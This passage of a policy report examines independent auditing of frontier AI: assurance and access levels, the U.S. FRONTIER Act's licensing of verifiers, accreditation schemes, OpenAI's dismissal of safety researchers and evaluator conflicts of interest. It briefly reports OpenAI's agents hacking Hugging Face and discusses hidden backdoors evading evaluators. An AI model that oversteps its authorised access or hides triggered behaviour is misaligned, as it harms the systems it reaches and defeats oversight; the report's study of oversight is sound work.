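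| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, the whole company and its hardware | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat, compromised chips |

They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain. Their cost estimates are also very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two evaluators that could gain work from such audits.

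The recommended minimum is low. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other industries would not call this an audit. The label is still useful because with it a developer could not present three weeks of questions as an examination of the whole company.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose Heron's developer states that the model cannot materially help anyone build a biological weapon. An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks testing the claim. It turns off the filters, asks Heron a private set of laboratory questions, reads the model's reasoning and finds that Heron gives no significant help.

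The auditor can report that result for those questions and methods, but it can't say that the developer's claim is true. Heron might do much better after fine-tuning on biology papers. The developer may say that it removed dangerous material from the training data, but the auditor can't check this. The auditor also hasn't confirmed that the version it tested is the one on sale.

An AAL-2 auditor has months to fine-tune Heron on biology data, repeat some of the developer's own tests and interview the people who approved the release. If the fine-tuned model answers the questions, the AAL-1 audit missed an ability that would matter to anyone who could fine-tune Heron or steal its weights. If the model still fails, the auditor can say that even much stronger efforts did not bring out the ability, and that the developer reported its own tests honestly, at least for the tests the auditor repeated.

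Even then, the developer might have a second model, trained for biology, that it never mentioned. "Materially help" is also partly a claim about people, so testing it properly would take a study of how people perform with and without Heron. Even full access to the weights can't replace that study.

Limited access matters less when an audit finds a dangerous capability. If Heron, with its filters off, correctly guides a novice through a step that novices normally fail, that seriously undermines the developer's claim about the model, whatever else the auditor didn't see. The auditor would still have to test the protected version before saying that the public can get the same help. A central body could therefore accept an AAL-1 audit as grounds for a warning, but not for declaring the model safe.

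### "Appropriate" access in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't say what that means in practice. A developer can meet the requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each of these terms.

AL1, the paper's reading of best practice, gives the evaluator black-box access, versions of the model without safeguards, the model's written reasoning, basic information about the model and at least 20 business days. The paper suggests this might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. AL2, the state of the art, adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests, and might suit a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed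 breakdown of the training data, with more than 20 business days to use them.

An AL describes the access an evaluator gets to test a model for dangerous capabilities, while an AAL describes how far to trust an audit. An AAL-1 audit could include AL2 access to the model and still provide very little information about the company.

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could clearly provide AL2 today. Many evaluations do not meet AL1 because they are too short. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had four days with Astra. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of answers an evaluator needs. Extra time is a poor substitute for deeper access, though, because a backdoor (harmful behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off) is very hard to find by asking questions, however long the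 evaluator has.

The three levels are the paper's interpretation, not the European Commission's, and the paper warns that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code. A deeper problem is that the Code defines best practice by what model providers already accept, so the minimum could fall if they all gave evaluators less access. A central body could prevent this by listing the required access itself.

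### What developers stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to be careful. A thief who takes a model's weights can run it without filters, and the developer can't get it back. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Trade secrets can leak in less obvious ways, since log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design. An evaluator with several clients may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. The findings can be dangerous too, because a transcript that shows how to get past Heron's biology filters would help an attacker.

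Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these dangers in an access-risk matrix. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and after consulting 39 experts. Part of the matrix looks like this:

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental leak |
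|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and see answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| See evaluation results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings describe how much each kind of access would contribute to a threat, not how likely the threat is. Even being able to ask the model questions gets a medium rating for theft, because someone could train a copy of the model on its answers. But paying customers can do that too, so it's little reason to deny evaluators the same access. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and note that some of the threats are hypothetical. The LLaMA leak came from outsiders whom a developer had invited to study its model, but most of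 their real examples did not.

Most of the proposed safeguards come from ordinary computer security. Developers can keep the model's weights in a computing environment from which nobody can export them, and issue logins that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators can together screen staff, log sessions and agree on when to delete data. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing the "clean team" from company mergers, a group that sees confidential material but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

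Sealed environments that protect both the model and the evaluator's tests are immature. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried them, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For the largest models, working on site or through remote tools is more realistic for now.

Hurel and colleagues propose contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours, which makes sense because the developer can fix them. But if the contract also stopped the evaluator from telling anyone else, the developer would decide whether anyone else found out. A standard should say that no confidentiality clause can block a report to the central body.

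### Access under the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, has two clauses that would give the yearly auditor and the IVO timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. Because an IVO would also have to assess internal use, its right to information would extend to models the developer never releases.

The clauses differ in how far the developer can restrict that access. A developer could make the yearly auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies, citing trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Restrictions on an IVO's access would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

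Unlike the IVO, the yearly auditor has no duty to report material limits on its access. Its report must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but a reader might have to work out what information was missing.

Disclosing a limit is better than hiding it, but the bill doesn't specify what should follow from a disclosed limit. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. Under such a rule, if Heron's developer refused without good reason to let an IVO fine-tune the model, the IVO would have to assume that fine-tuning might reveal something dangerous. The Under Secretary could probably add this rule to the minimum requirements for assessments.

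"Reasonably necessary" will also cause arguments, because neither clause mentions weights, fine-tuning or versions without safeguards. A developer that wrongly refused an IVO would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order access. The maximum fine is about a fifth of daily revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which has $5 billion in revenue over three years. A much larger company might prefer to pay the fine for a few weeks, until after a release. It would be safer to list the minimum access in the regulations and to name someone who can settle disputes within days.

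The public would see less than the IVO. Developers could redact the published report to protect things like trade secrets and their methods of preventing risk, as long as they described and justified each redaction. The reports and supporting material that reach the Under Secretary would be exempt from public-records requests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

For now, evaluators depend heavily on the goodwill of individual employees. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident. Their main technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

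Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets. Wang wrote that the stated reason for her firing was accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

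OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they broke the policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes a company statement that the breach was wider than the researchers' open letter suggested, but OpenAI has not made the details public. The company suspected a leak about the internal design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal. The researchers deny being behind the leak.

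The public evidence doesn't show who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also as an ordinary security precaution. A company might give a vague reason because it has no good one, or because it doesn't discuss personnel matters.

Either way, informal contact served the evaluator badly. If OpenAI is right, secrets may have left the company through private chats that kept no record. If the researchers are right, a developer can silence an evaluator's best sources by firing them. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The FRONTIER Act's duty to report limits would not solve this, because an evaluator can't report that it missed a warning if it never knew anyone wanted to give one.

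The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Written rules would help whichever account of the firings is true. They could name the permitted channels and forbidden subjects, give the evaluator more than one contact, and protect staff who answer questions within those limits.

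OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. It later reported a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic set clearer limits in October, when it announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" and said its employees should share information with them, except in categories it considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

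The arrangement is at least clear to Anthropic's employees. But the exception would keep it below AAL-3 and could weaken other evidence. A model's architecture affects how much of its thinking appears in its written reasoning, so an evaluator who doesn't know the architecture can't easily tell how much is missing.

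## Deciding who may evaluate

The choice of evaluator matters more when a developer has to give more access. At present, developers mostly decide for themselves which organisations are competent to test a system like Heron with its filters off and trustworthy enough to read the developer's internal records. In many older industries, a chain of bodies that check one another decides who may evaluate, and most proposals for AI adopt some part of that chain.

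### How accreditation works in other industries

Customers of a laboratory that tests drinking water for lead can't tell whether its results are right, so they rely on an accreditation body to confirm that it is competent. In Britain the government has appointed one national accreditation body, UKAS. Its assessors read the laboratory's records, watch staff run the test and check how they calibrate their instruments. The laboratory also has to show that its results are right, often by joining a comparison in which many laboratories test the same water. UKAS then publishes a list of the exact tests that the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited to test for lead must show that it can also test for bacteria before its accreditation covers that test.

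Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, write the rules for each link in the chain.

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Main demands | Fit with AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Impartiality, competent assessors, no selling of the services they accredit | Good, if the body can find assessors who understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Methods that suit their purpose, estimates of uncertainty, checks on results, full records | Good for logs and statistics, poor for tests that nobody has validated |
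| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Consistent professional judgement of whether something meets set requirements | Good for reviewing safeguards and procedures, once there are requirements to inspect against |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes and services | Clear criteria, and a decision by someone who did not do the evaluation | Poor while models change often and nobody has agreed criteria for "safe" |

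An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would run tests like a laboratory, review a developer's practices like an inspector, and sign an opinion on whether those practices are adequate, which is close to what a certifier does. No single standard in the table covers all three kinds of work.

Validation is the hardest requirement to meet. An assessor can check a water laboratory by adding a known amount of lead to clean water and seeing whether the laboratory finds it, but nobody can make a frontier model with a known amount of ability to help a terrorist. ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories use methods they developed themselves, but they must show that those methods work. An accreditation body could train a small model with a hidden ability and see which applicants find it. That would expose weak evaluators, although finding a planted ability in a small model is only weak evidence that an evaluator could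 find an unplanned one in Heron.

The need to change tests quickly is less of an obstacle to accreditation than it seems. Some accreditation bodies already grant a "flexible scope", under which they assess how a laboratory develops and checks new methods, then let it change its tests without applying again each time. This would suit AI evaluation, where models beat AISI's hardest network the first time the institute used it.

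Singapore has also proposed a new standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore Champions New Global AI Testing Standardisation Efforts* presents it as a way to make results easier to reproduce and compare. If adopted, the standard would give assessors an agreed method to check evaluators against.

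### Five ways to admit an evaluator

Schemes and proposals for AI differ mainly in who checks an evaluator's competence and whether anyone does so before the work begins. Singapore and CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, each run a voluntary accreditation scheme. Illinois has written a competence test into law. Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register, the FRONTIER Act would have them licensed, and the EU's AI Act has member states designate them.

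| Route | Who decides | Check before the work starts | What the evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accreditation (Singapore, CREST) | A subsidiary of a government agency, or an industry body | Technical skill, methods and the running of the firm | A credential to show customers; other firms may do the same work |
| Competence test without a licence (Illinois) | The developer that hires the auditor | None by the state | The right to perform the yearly audit |
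| Registration (Anthropic's draft) | The Commerce Department keeps the register | No licence | The right to assess developers and their models |
| Licence (FRONTIER Act) | The Under Secretary | Independence and every part of a written plan | The right to assess the largest developers continuously |
| Designation as a notified body (EU AI Act) | A national authority, subject to objections from the European Commission and other member states | Competence, independence, insurance and confidentiality | The right to assess certain high-risk systems, but not general-purpose models |

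**Voluntary accreditation.** The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026. It planned to launch the programme in the third quarter but launched it on 14 October. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among the seven firms that had expressed early interest, according to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, may not have applied yet.

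AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting testing firms. Assessors compare the testing services a firm claims to offer with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expect a commitment to do business in Singapore. Applying is free. Accreditation lasts 12 months, so firms have to keep showing that they are up to date.

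The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to the system. Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证* reports IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, as saying that accreditation recognises particular abilities a firm has proved, not an ability to do every kind of test. This narrow scope, like the water laboratory's, is the part of the scheme most worth copying.

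Singapore's certification programme is meant for firms that test business applications, such as a bank's chatbot. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the programme grew out of a trial of 30 applications from 14 sectors. A firm could pass without showing that it can test whether Heron would help with biological weapons.

So far the programme has produced only a list of five names. In May, Vulcan's co-founder Alex Leung told The Straits Times that many testers may just run public benchmarks or generic attack prompts against a client's system, which he called a useful start but not enough. It is too early to know whether accreditation keeps such testers out. The foundation could find out by giving the same flawed application to accredited and unaccredited firms and comparing the flaws they find.

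CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, launched an accreditation in August for firms that test the security of AI systems. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), CREST assesses a firm's staff, methods, tools and quality controls, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The firm must also hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), or apply for both accreditations together. The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, plugins and the software it can reach. That suits a company worried that someone will hijack its AI assistant, but it is not a check for dangerous knowledge in the underlying model.

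Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports on ten firms that passed a different CREST scheme, launched in July. That scheme covers how firms use AI in their own penetration tests, so passing it is not evidence that a firm can test AI.

Voluntary accreditation schemes help buyers who want a good evaluator but can't recognise one. They do little to stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, because the developer can hire an unaccredited firm.

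Illinois requires large frontier AI developers to have independent audits but sets few limits on who may perform them. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state with such a requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety (see also Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

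No official approves the auditor in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether the auditor is competent. The audit report must list the people involved, which lets the state question their expertise, but only after the audit. The competence requirement is also easy to meet. An accounting firm that once hired a former AI researcher as a consultant could argue that it qualifies. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI safety.

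The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same competence test for its yearly compliance audit but reserves licences for IVOs. This distinction makes sense because judging a company's rules takes more expertise than checking whether the company followed them.

In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) suggested that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and perhaps rate them on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. According to Reuters, the company's October draft bill would only require evaluators to register.

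Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers it the bare minimum to license auditors. In a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he argued that without licensing, auditors will compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Bullock also found that Anthropic's draft bill gives officials almost no power to write further rules, so they might struggle to add a competence test later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later said the company would soon have proposals on requirements for evaluators. The company was still working out how to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

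A register is still better than none because officials can see who is doing the evaluations. But buyers may mistake an official listing for a sign of quality.

**Designation in the EU.** A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products against EU law. Under the AI Act, an applicant tells its national authority which kinds of AI system it wants to assess, and shows that it is competent, independent, insured and able to protect confidential information. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents.

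Notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems, including some facial recognition systems and AI in medical devices that already need an outside check. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as sorting job applications, the provider does its own assessment. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models like Heron, which the Commission's AI Office supervises. If a company built a medical device on Heron, a notified body might assess the device, but it would not examine whether Heron could help someone attack a power grid. An outside evaluator does not need to be a notified body to test a general-purpose model under the Code of Practice.

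### Applying for a licence under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose a firm called Larkspur wants to become an IVO and assess Heron's developer. It has 40 staff who are good at testing hacking ability, but no biologists. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, Larkspur would have to send the Under Secretary a plan.

The plan would describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods Larkspur would use to judge a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and fixes. It would explain how Larkspur would recommend corrections, check that the developer made them, and update its methods as models change. It would also give the technical qualifications of the people doing the work and name any subcontractors.

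Larkspur could fill its gap in biology by naming a university laboratory as a subcontractor. For its share of the work, the laboratory would have to follow the same rules as Larkspur on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This lets small specialists take part without having to write a plan for judging a whole company.

The Under Secretary would then have to find at least that Larkspur has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation.

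Nobody could honestly make the second finding, because no testing plan can ensure that Heron is acceptably safe. Larkspur can find problems and recommend fixes, but the developer decides whether to carry them out. The Under Secretary would license nobody if she or he took the wording literally, and could approve almost any well-written plan by ignoring it. It would be better to ask whether the plan is likely to catch serious failures, and to have Larkspur submit evidence of what its methods have caught and missed.

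The regulations must also provide for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks, which would only advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A biology panel could tell whether the laboratory's questions are a fair test of the skills an attacker would need. But the bill leaves open who may sit on the panels. Their members would probably come from the same small field as the applicants, so a panellist might have to judge a competitor or a former colleague.

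The list of what a plan must contain leaves out the applicant's own security, a serious gap given what an IVO could see. Anthropic's June framework would have evaluators protect their access in proportion to the harm that misuse could cause. The bill also sets no deadline for deciding applications and no expiry date for licences. The Under Secretary can revoke a licence on several grounds, but would have to establish that something had gone wrong. If licences expired every year, as accreditation does in Singapore, Larkspur would have to prove it was still competent. The Under Secretary could probably deal with all three points in the regulations.

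Under an earlier discussion draft in Congress, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have licensed and overseen IVOs instead, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One advantage was that CAISI tests models itself, so it has some experience of which methods work. The new Under Secretary could ask CAISI for help, but the July text's licensing provisions do not require it.

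### The theory of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea behind licensed private verifiers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to regulate AI in detail, while companies that regulate themselves are not accountable to the public. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a private regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to achieve that outcome at a lower cost, and the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail.

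Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, Fathom, has promoted a version of this in state legislatures under the name IVO. In that version, developers volunteer for verification, and those that pass get some protection if someone later sues them over harm. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and gives the legal protection to the IVO instead. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

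An IVO would also have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, because it could recommend changes to a developer but not order them. The draft from Anthropic, Clark's company, is even further from the theory because it leaves out the licence that gives the government control over the market.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, gives a more practical reason to license private verifiers rather than have CAISI run the tests. The tests needed to show a model is safe do not exist yet, and somebody has to invent them quickly and rebuild them as models improve. The piece credits the strongest independent work to a few small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Several licensed groups could try different approaches at once, while a single government laboratory might settle on one.

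The theory depends on the government being able to tell which private regulators are doing a bad job. With self-driving cars it could count crashes, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose a lax IVO has three clients, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a strict IVO has three clients with a 0.5% chance each. If the risks are independent, the lax IVO has about a 74% chance of a clean record after five years (0.98¹⁵), against about 93% for the strict one. A clean record would therefore barely distinguish them, and waiting for a catastrophe to expose the lax one is a poor way to regulate.

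Smaller incidents would provide more data. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The Under Secretary could compare the incident records of different IVOs' clients and check whether each IVO had noticed the weaknesses that led to the incidents. The comparison could still mislead, because a careful developer may detect and report more incidents than a careless one.

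### Whether the market would work

The most immediate problem is the shortage of evaluators, which Anthropic's June framework also acknowledges. Licensing would at first reduce their number further, because an applicant that employs many former AI company staff might fail the independence test.

However, only a handful of developers are big enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so the country would not need hundreds of licensed firms. The legal requirement should also attract new firms. Anthropic suggests that governments speed this up by funding new organisations that want to become evaluators.

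The bill allows for the shortage by starting developers' one-year deadline only when the first suitable licence is issued, but that single licence starts the year for every top-tier developer. If Larkspur were still the only licensed IVO a year later, it could charge almost anything, and some developers might miss the deadline through no fault of their own. If no applicant qualified, the year would never start, and the largest developers would face only the yearly compliance audit. A cautious Under Secretary who set licensing standards too high could leave the public with less protection than an imperfect IVO would give.

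Strict requirements also favour firms that can afford lawyers and months of unpaid preparation. Accreditation need not exclude smaller specialists, since some passed in Singapore alongside PwC. However, that scheme is free and requires much less of applicants than the FRONTIER Act would. The Act's legal immunity should help small firms, which might not be able to get insurance against a catastrophe, but it also removes one reason to be careful. Licensing evaluators separately for each type of risk would be a safer way to make entry easier. Larkspur could then be licensed to evaluate only hacking risks, and the biology laboratory could hold its own licence.

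Bullock's worry about a race to the bottom is a good argument for licences, but a licence only sets a minimum. Each IVO would write its own plan. If Larkspur's plan included 20 days of fine-tuning and a rival's included five, and the Under Secretary approved both, Heron's developer could avoid trouble by hiring the rival. The bill's minimum requirements for assessments could narrow the gap. Public ratings like those Anthropic suggested might also make strictness an advantage for evaluators whose clients care about their own reputations. How much pressure to be lenient remains depends largely on who chooses and pays the evaluator.

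The hardest objection to answer is that officials would have to judge methods nobody has validated. The Washington Examiner piece cites the lack of tests as a reason to use private verifiers, but this lack is also a reason not to rely on plan approval. If nobody knows how much testing a model needs, the Under Secretary can't know whether Larkspur's plan is adequate.

Officials don't need to know the best method to reject a bad one. They could turn down an applicant that keeps no logs, tunes its prompts on the same tasks whose results it reports, or can't find an ability planted in a small model. Licensing can probably keep out incompetent evaluators, but it is much less likely to identify which competent one would notice a danger that nobody has seen before.

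The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, would report to Congress every year on how many licensed IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what was keeping others out of the market and how independent they were from the AI industry. The first report would be due within a year of the bill becoming law, only about six months after the deadline for the licensing rules, so few IVOs might be licensed by then.

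Later reports could show whether the shortage was easing, but Congress would have to act on them. The GAO would have to recommend ways to protect IVOs' independence, but not ways to increase their number. It would not have to examine the quality of their assessments, so the figures could mislead, because the quickest way to license more IVOs is to approve weaker plans.

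## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A licence would limit which firms may assess Heron, but Heron's developer could still choose among them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, requires the developer to "retain" a licensed IVO, so the developer would pick the firm and negotiate the fee. Unless regulations prevented it, the developer could also hire a different IVO after a harsh report.

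### How the market rewards leniency

This arrangement can bias the results even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose ten honest evaluators each have a contract with a developer. Five are strict and five are lenient because they judge borderline findings differently. Each year developers renew 90% of the lenient evaluators' contracts but only 60% of the strict ones', perhaps because strict evaluators take up more staff time. After three years, an average of 3.6 lenient and 1.1 strict evaluators remain. Lenient evaluators then hold about three-quarters of the remaining contracts, even though no evaluator has changed a finding. Any evaluator that notices the pattern also has a reason to soften its reports.

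Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a similar problem in credit ratings. The economists Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

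More competition between evaluators would not necessarily help. The theory of regulatory markets relies on private regulators competing for clients, but in a 2012 model of credit ratings by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, greater competition reduced the quality of information, because a company with more agencies to choose from has a better chance of finding a generous one.

### Credits, early access and jobs

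An AI evaluator can depend on a developer without charging it for evaluations. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, uses companies' models without paying for all the computing power, and works with models that are not yet public. METR disclosed that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR reported. It says it takes no other payment from AI companies or their employees.

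Early access is harder to replace than money. An evaluator that loses a donor can look for another, but only Heron's developer can let it test Heron before release. Some groups depend less on developers than others. A Redwood Research staff member who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be a setback for Redwood but "by no means an existential threat".

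Personal ties can also bias an evaluation. METR disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. People with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Someone evaluating Heron who hopes to work for its developer has a reason to be lenient.

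Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that the reverse move, from developer to evaluator, also creates conflicts of interest. A former employee may become an evaluator while still holding shares in the developer that they can't yet sell. If those shares are worth $2 million and an honest but unfavorable report would cut their value by 5%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $100,000.

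Some evaluators also sell the developer's products or advise it on other matters. Accenture, whose staff are to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that their press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Koivula and Tlaie recall the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. There is no evidence that Accenture would do the same, but an alarming report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's own sales.

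The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. If five evaluators test Heron and the developer blocks the one unfavourable report, the four published reports mislead the public even though each is honest. In its June framework, Anthropic proposed that evaluators withhold certain confidential details, such as a model's architecture, cost and size, but otherwise generally be free to publish, including any concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. A central body could require that freedom in every contract.

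The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, has tried to limit its dependence on frontier developers. It accepts computing credits from them but no cash, according to an interview summary, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched AVERI in January 2026. At launch it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff and two years of work.

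Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, names AVERI's main donors and says that none provides a majority of its funding. Several current and former employees of frontier developers also gave money, but no current executives did. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits. Some of AVERI's money comes from groups that want more auditing, including Fathom, which promotes IVO legislation, and an AI insurance company that writes standards for auditors to check.

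AVERI can also refuse developers' money more easily than most evaluators can, because it is mainly a think tank that works on auditing standards and runs only pilot audits. A firm that makes its living from evaluations can't refuse that money unless somebody else pays for the work.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when someone other than the audited plant pays the auditor. Since 1996, a court order had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

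The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team needed people with relevant science and engineering degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors that filed false reports.

But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses, saying they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

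The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that had to hire these private auditors, and ran through 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the ordinary system and moved the other 233, selected at random, to a new one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
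- Independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

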